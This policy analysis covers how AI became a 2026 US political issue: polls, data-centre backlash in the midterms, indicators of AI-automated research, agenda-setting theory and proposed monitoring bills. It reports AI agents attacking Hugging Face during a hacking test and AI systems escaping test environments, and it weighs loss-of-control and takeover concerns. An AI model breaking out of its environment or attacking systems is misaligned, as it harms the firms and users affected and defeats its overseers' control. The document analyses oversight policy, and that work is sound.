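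Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone for its July poll and finished on the 19th, two days before OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fewer than half a per cent named technology, which is at most five or six people. The share was 1 per cent in August and September, but it was also 1 per cent in April, before any of the summer's events, so the rise after July may not be a response to them. When so few people name technology, one or two more can move the rounded figure from below 0.5 to 1 per cent.

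Gallup may have counted some answers about AI under other categories. It could have put "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment and a complaint about data centres under the environment. But even if every answer in those two categories had been about AI, the total for September would have been only about 3 per cent.

People express much more concern about AI when a poll question mentions it. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60 per cent said the same of illegal immigration. In Gallup's September poll, ten times as many people named immigration as named technology. The questions are not equivalent, since people may worry about immigration for reasons that have nothing to do with work. Still, people who hear "AI" in a list of possible threats only have to agree, while Gallup's respondents have to think of it themselves and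 put it ahead of prices and the government. Polls that mention AI therefore overstate how much people think about it the rest of the time.

Gallup's question, by contrast, understates public concern. The environment scores no higher than technology, yet few politicians would conclude that voters don't care about it.

### What the exit poll can show

The strongest sign that salience rose came from an NBC exit poll on election day. In that poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23 per cent) or major (33 per cent) factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

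The gap between the exit poll's 56 per cent and Gallup's 1 per cent does not show that salience rose sharply in two months, because the exit poll used another prompted question and voters could call several issues major factors. In a Pew Research Center survey before the election, 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

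AI ranked lower in polls that compared it with other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI. In a Marquette poll, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them as a less important issue than the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

Accounts also differ on what the exit-poll question covered. The Free Press Journal and the law firm Crowell & Moring say it covered AI and data centres together. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, give the same percentages for data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers" when reporting the network's own exit poll, which also found that they were a major factor for over half of voters. Whichever description is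 right, a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI could have given the same answer.

The CBS results also show that concern about an issue doesn't always decide how people vote. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. However, many Democrats campaigned against data centres, so some of their supporters may have picked up the view from the candidates.

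Even so, 23 per cent of voters called something connected with AI crucial to their choice, which is a large share. The salience of AI probably rose during the campaign, though the exit poll cannot show by how much.

### Data centres, jobs and loss of control

Public opinion turned against data centres quickly, while belief in the larger danger did not change. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 Heatmap poll that found the public evenly split, with 44 per cent in favour of data centres. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that Annenberg polls put opposition at 49 per cent early in 2026 and 61 per cent that summer. In the NBC exit poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a data centre in their community. Only the Annenberg figures come from the same pollster, so the full series does not measure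 the change precisely, but opposition clearly rose.

People also acted on this view. Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures to restrict data centres, and by one tally voters sided against the industry in all but one. These places were not a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Still, a vote that can stop a data centre from being built is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer.

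It is less clear how much of this anger is about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for both higher energy prices and people's fear of being replaced. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are also the ones who oppose local data centres. If Steinhauser is right, the data centre is a symbol in Kingdon's sense, as the CAT scanner was for the cost of medicine.

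People's own explanations suggest that local harm matters more. In August 2026 the researchers writing in Talking Points Memo surveyed 1,000 adults, of whom 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities, and asked for reasons without suggesting any. Environmental damage came up in 28 per cent of responses, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility bills in 10 per cent. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. This evidence suggests that building quieter data centres that use less water and power could remove much of the opposition without making AI any safer, although a symbol can influence people without their mentioning it.

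Jobs are a more personal and growing worry for many people. Gallup found that 27 per cent of American workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). That is far below the 84 per cent of voters who see AI as a threat to workers in general. Most people apparently expect AI to take somebody else's job, which is a weaker reason to change their vote than fear of losing their own.

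Fear of losing control of AI is widespread when pollsters ask about it. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found in October that about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that 64 per cent of respondents to the same poll said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Those who answered "too fast" may not have been worried about AI systems improving themselves, since they could equally have been thinking of new software at work or a building site nearby.

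*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But the university's Brian O'Neill said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Uncontrollable AI was therefore not the leading fear, even when the pollster mentioned it.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, said his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but said he could do nothing to control how AI develops. Residents who dislike a proposed data centre can attend a meeting or vote against it, but people who fear losing control of AI have no such opportunity. They may not know which party to support either, since about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI.

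Data centres may also hold public attention for longer than an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Downs expected public interest in most problems to fade, but people who live near a data centre hear it every day and get a power bill every month, while few of them noticed any effect of the breach.

Politicians have responded to local complaints about data centres. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the future "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he said the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but he still lost to a Democrat who promised a moratorium. Six days after the election, the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from data-centre costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill covers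 much more than data centres, so voters' anger may not explain the margin.

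## Whether an AI acceleration would itself focus attention

Outsiders cannot observe how much of its research an AI company hands over to AI systems. They have to rely on a few indicators, most of which the companies produce. Data centres are easier to notice because residents can hear them.

### What outsiders can see

The most direct figure comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that its model Claude led less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising the work. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

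A share like this can jump even if the model improves smoothly. If a company had 100 research projects that were about equally hard to lead, a model slightly below the necessary level would lead none of them, and a slightly better model would lead most. The rise to 26 per cent therefore shows that Claude's role changed a lot, but not how much faster the research went.

METR, a non-profit outside the AI companies, tests models and estimates each one's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

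METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and from Anthropic were closer to four months. Over a year, the horizon grows about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and a little over 3-fold if it doubles every seven months. By May 2026 the newest model had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

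OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

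Other evidence is less favourable to the companies' account. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found in September that the best score had risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. So AI systems may be doing much more of the research without yet speeding up progress. A shortage of computing power could be holding progress back, or the effects could take longer to appear. Either way, officials who would rather not deal with an acceleration can cite Epoch's index as credible evidence that progress is steady.

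### Birkland's criteria, one by one

Birkland wrote his criteria for events, and an AI acceleration is a trend, so we should expect it to fit them poorly. Checking each criterion is still useful because the reasons for the poor fit suggest what might change it.

An acceleration is not sudden in his sense, because researchers might not agree on when it started until years later. But the figures come out on particular days, and DeLeo and colleagues found that an indicator can affect the agenda as a plane crash does if it rises fast enough.

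An AI acceleration would be a rare event, since nobody has lived through one. But AI companies announce new records every few weeks, and Birkland warned that frequent events may stop focusing attention. People may therefore have stopped reading about these records by the time one matters most.

Faster research does not itself hurt anyone, so it could qualify as a focusing event only by revealing the possibility of greater harm. The argument for that possibility has several steps, and a legislator can doubt any of them: AI systems do more of the research, people check less of it, a flaw passes from one model to its successors, and eventually a system does serious damage that nobody can stop.

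The harm wouldn't fall on a definable community either, because the people who worry about an acceleration think it threatens everyone. AI researchers come closest to a community of interest. They see the newest systems first, their jobs are among those at stake, and more than a thousand of them organised a petition in July.

An AI acceleration least fits the criterion that the public and officials should learn of the event together. Employees at AI companies see the results before anyone else, and the companies decide what to publish. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, said in August that Washington is "essentially flying blind".

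| Criterion | AI acceleration | Break-in by AI agents | Insider's public warning | Wave of layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | No clear start | Yes | Yes | Partly, since cuts can build up over months |
| Rare | Yes, but records are frequent | Less so after several in 2026 | Less so with each warning | No, though layoffs due to AI are newer |
| Harmful | Only potentially | A little, with more possible | Only potentially | Yes |
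| Definable community | No | Yes, the firms attacked and their users | No | Yes, the workers and their towns |
| Everyone learns at once | No | Only if nobody delays disclosure | Yes, but the insider picks the day | Mostly |

Birkland would probably not count the insider's warning as a potential focusing event, for the same reason that he excludes protest marches.

Layoffs best fit the criteria of harm and community. The affected workers and their employers can be identified, and the workers have representatives in Congress. But people would argue about whether AI played any part, because an employer can blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or keep quiet about AI when it was the cause. If officials did respond, they would most likely treat the layoffs as an employment problem and offer benefits or retraining.

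### The case that it stays too abstract

An acceleration could easily remain a creeping crisis, and the events of mid-September 2026 support this view. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the founder of xAI all backed the call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a slower pace.

President Trump dismissed the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. A president could hardly have called the Exxon Valdez spill a hoax while television showed the polluted beaches. People who warn of an acceleration have no victims or wreckage to point to, only an argument that politicians can reject at little political risk.

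Johnson's House had one working week left before its election break, and substantive action on AI was unlikely, according to WLRN. That week the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on the cost of powering data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would require state regulators to consider making the largest sites pay in full for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it, but the House had at least voted on electricity costs, while the main frontier-AI bills stayed in committee.

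The speed of AI progress is another difficulty. Seventeen months passed between the Exxon Valdez wreck and the Oil Pollution Act. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about nineteenfold in 17 months. Legislators who started work the day they noticed the trend might finish a law about systems that companies had long since replaced. But a trend this fast is harder to mistake for a background condition than one that takes decades, like antibiotic resistance.

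Bird flu is the best example of an indicator that moved officials without many victims. But specialists could explain what each human infection might lead to, whereas specialists on AI agree much less about what a 26 per cent share of research indicates. An indicator's abstractness may therefore be a smaller obstacle than disagreement among experts, which would shrink if one side's forecasts kept coming true.

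### Routes onto the agenda

An incident can also draw attention to the acceleration itself. At the end of August, Whitesides and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to track how well AI systems do AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers how much of that work goes ahead without human review, and would have to test new models for this ability before release. Harrigan's office said, however, that companies could choose whether to take part.

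Whitesides argued for the bill by pointing out that AI systems had recently escaped from their test environments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, not building a new model, so the breach was only loosely related to the acceleration. Whitesides connected the two by saying that when machines train machines, small glitches can "snowball into major security risks fast". This is coupling in Kingdon's sense, and it shows that a policy entrepreneur can link an abstract trend to an event that was mostly about something else.

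Insiders also helped prompt the same bill. In a release, the office of Rep. George Whitesides called it a direct response to Pacing the Frontier, the employees' petition, which more than 1,300 people had signed by then. The president flatly rejected the September warnings that AI could kill everyone, whereas the petition gave legislators a specific request that they could turn into a modest bill. The comparison is limited, since introducing a bill is far easier than changing a president's mind.

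A symbol might also make the trend concrete. In 1974 scientists proposed that common industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and for ten years the chemical industry successfully resisted regulation. Then, in 1985, researchers reported a severe seasonal thinning of ozone over Antarctica. People called this pattern in the measurements a hole, and two years later most governments that mattered agreed to the Montreal Protocol. An AI acceleration has no comparable symbol yet, though the data centre comes closest. At least one politician has linked data centres to AI development more broadly. According to Crowell & Moring, William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development.

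Officials may also notice what the systems can do by using them. A legislator whose staff needed two days to write a briefing last year, and now get a good draft in ten minutes, can tell that something has changed without hearing it from METR. But using a model shows how capable it is, not who built it. The legislator may also conclude that AI is extremely useful and that Congress should leave it alone.

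The remaining route is an indicator with a threshold agreed in advance, which could work like the death-toll milestones of COVID-19. A government could decide now, for example, to hold an inquiry once AI systems lead half the research at any large company. In June, however, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned in comments on a proposed federal framework for frontier AI that the metrics for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build better ones, did not yet exist.

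Companies would also have a reason to stay below a threshold. Suppose AI leads 52 of a company's 100 projects. The company could assign a nominal human leader to three of them and report 49 per cent, much as the British government lowered its unemployment count. A threshold would need an outside auditor and a definition that the companies could not change.

### The FRONTIER Act and AI that builds AI

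The revisions to the FRONTIER Act show how much the treatment of this subject had changed by the end of 2026. The July version focused on disasters. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

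The summary does not mention AI systems that build other AI systems. If AI went from leading a quarter of a company's research to leading nearly all of it, that change alone would not meet the definition. The definition covers foreseeable harm, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but would first have to link the change to a particular kind of disaster, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

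*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, complains that "we can see a lot, but still only act on large events". Developers would have to report four kinds of incident, three of which require no actual harm. The bill also covered some of the activity behind an acceleration, which takes place inside companies before they release anything. Large developers would have to publish how they decide on internal use of their models, and report any catastrophic risk from that use.

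Trahan's reworked version goes further by adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Trahan published a new summary on 19 November but had not published the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Disclosure and audits would begin to produce the independent indicator that outsiders lack, though they would not themselves slow an acceleration. A later Congress could set a threshold for that indicator.

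Trahan's reason for adding the clause is uncertain. The sponsors already knew about the breach when they introduced the original bill without the clause, and Representative Erin Houchin cited the escape in the release from Trahan's office. Something else may therefore have prompted the addition, such as the petition, Anthropic's index or the Democrats' victory. But the sponsors introduced the bill only two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, so the clause could also be a delayed response to the breach. The clause does show that an acceleration can get into a serious legislative draft without having hurt anyone, though there has not yet been a vote on the clause.

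### Would a warning shot help?

Trahan said in a statement archived by Capitol Releases that Congress "needs to act before the next major incident". But many people who worry about AI expect governments to act after a warning shot, a visible incident that signals a larger danger without itself being a catastrophe.

Sceptics reply that governments would misread the warning or fail to act on it, and they cite COVID-19. Whatever caused the pandemic, it showed what a new virus could do, so governments had good reason to restrict gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous. Few people profit from this research, yet governments went on funding it, and about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from President Biden's main spending package. The sceptics conclude that governments will also fail with AI, where whole industries gain from going ahead and the danger is harder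 to explain.

The pandemic laws of 2020 support the sceptics, since none of the eleven was designed to prevent the next pandemic. Later events are more mixed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending a new policy. That month the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, though without the United States and with no direct means of enforcing it. So the sceptics were too pessimistic about whether governments would ever act, but a five-year delay is long if AI systems are improving several-fold each year.

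Their opponents also list dangers that governments handled before any disaster. The United States paid to secure nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, governments and companies repaired computers before the year 2000, and astronomers receive public money to track asteroids. These cases show that officials can act on a forecast, but none required a profitable industry to slow down. They are therefore better evidence of whether a government would pay for AI monitoring than of whether it would restrict AI research.

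Another argument for optimism is that uncontrolled AI would endanger leaders and their families along with everyone else. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 offers some support. Within ten months of coming close to nuclear war, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. COVID-19 is less encouraging. It was most dangerous to older people, including many members of Congress, and put President Trump in hospital in October 2020, but Congress still concentrated on relief. Leaders who think the danger is a hoax also won't be moved by the risk to themselves.

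A further position holds that the outcome depends on what people have prepared before the event. A historical review of how warning shots led to international agreements compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and finds agreements more likely under five conditions:

- An expert institution that governments trust already exists.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
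- The main governments have compatible interests.
- A solution is ready to use.

Chernobyl met most of these conditions. After the Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and its source was soon beyond dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency, to which the Soviet Union already belonged, had experts who could draft a treaty. Within five months it had produced two binding conventions, covering early notice of nuclear accidents and assistance after them. The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan, so severity alone does not explain the difference.

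The ozone agreement also depended on preparation. The United Nations already had a forum for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading producer of the chemicals, came to support regulation once it expected to sell substitutes. These conditions do not guarantee quick cooperation. During COVID-19, the World Health Organization already existed and the harm reached every country, but governments disagreed about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines, and took more than three years to negotiate an agreement.

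The review draws its conditions from well-known cases with known outcomes, so the conditions were bound to fit. "Compatible interests" is also close to saying that governments agreed because they were willing to agree. The oil-spill bill is a useful check because it was ready for 14 years and three large spills did not get it passed. A prepared proposal improves the odds that an event leads to a law, but supporters may have to wait through several events.

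An acceleration meets few of the five conditions. No international body combines technical knowledge of AI with the standing to draft a treaty that the United States and China would both sign. No harm has crossed a border, and the proposed solutions depend partly on metrics that nobody has built. A serious break-in affecting several countries would meet more of the conditions, though investigators might disagree over whether to blame the model, its developer or the person who gave it instructions.

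An event that produces no treaty can still help shape the response to the next one. Within nine months of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the model. The people behind the 2026 bills are also gaining influence. In November, House Democrats elected Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's sponsor, to their fourth-highest post, and from January he will help set the House's agenda. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a second bill, on testing, auditing and disclosure.

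### An event can lead to the wrong response

If an incident puts an acceleration on the agenda, it will also shape what officials do. People who have just watched AI agents break into a company ask how to prevent break-ins. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the Hugging Face breach. The bill would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

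In November the same two members introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company could generally release a model only after following the agency's recommendations. The reviews MeriTalk describes do not test whether a model can do AI research.

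Both bills may be worth passing, but a company could comply fully with both while AI systems took over all of its research, as long as the agents stayed inside its network and the finished models refused to help with weapons. Congress might then believe it had dealt with dangerous AI, and public interest would fade as Downs described. A warning shot could therefore make a law on the acceleration less likely.

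The mismatch need not be complete. Automated research works best when agents can run for days with little supervision, so strict rules on containing them would probably slow the research somewhat. Officials can also respond to more than the incident itself. Whitesides took the breach as a reason to monitor self-improvement, while Gottheimer and Lawler took it as a reason to monitor agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are targeting the outcome that worries them most. In early September they announced plans for a permanent ban on building "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. That definition could be very hard to apply, since developers and critics already disagree about what current systems can do.

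An acceleration might also lead a government to spend more on the AI race. The same indicator can look like a loss of control to some people and a lead over China to others. Federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 heavily emphasized international rivalry, and in 2026 even supporters of regulation used the same language. Houchin argued that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

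The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, is a discouraging precedent. It hurt nobody and was mainly a demonstration of technical ability, yet it seized the attention of the American public and Congress. Within ten months the United States passed a law creating NASA, its space agency, and it then spent heavily to overtake the Soviet Union. If the US government learned that a Chinese company's AI systems were leading most of its research, it might well respond by trying to automate American research faster.
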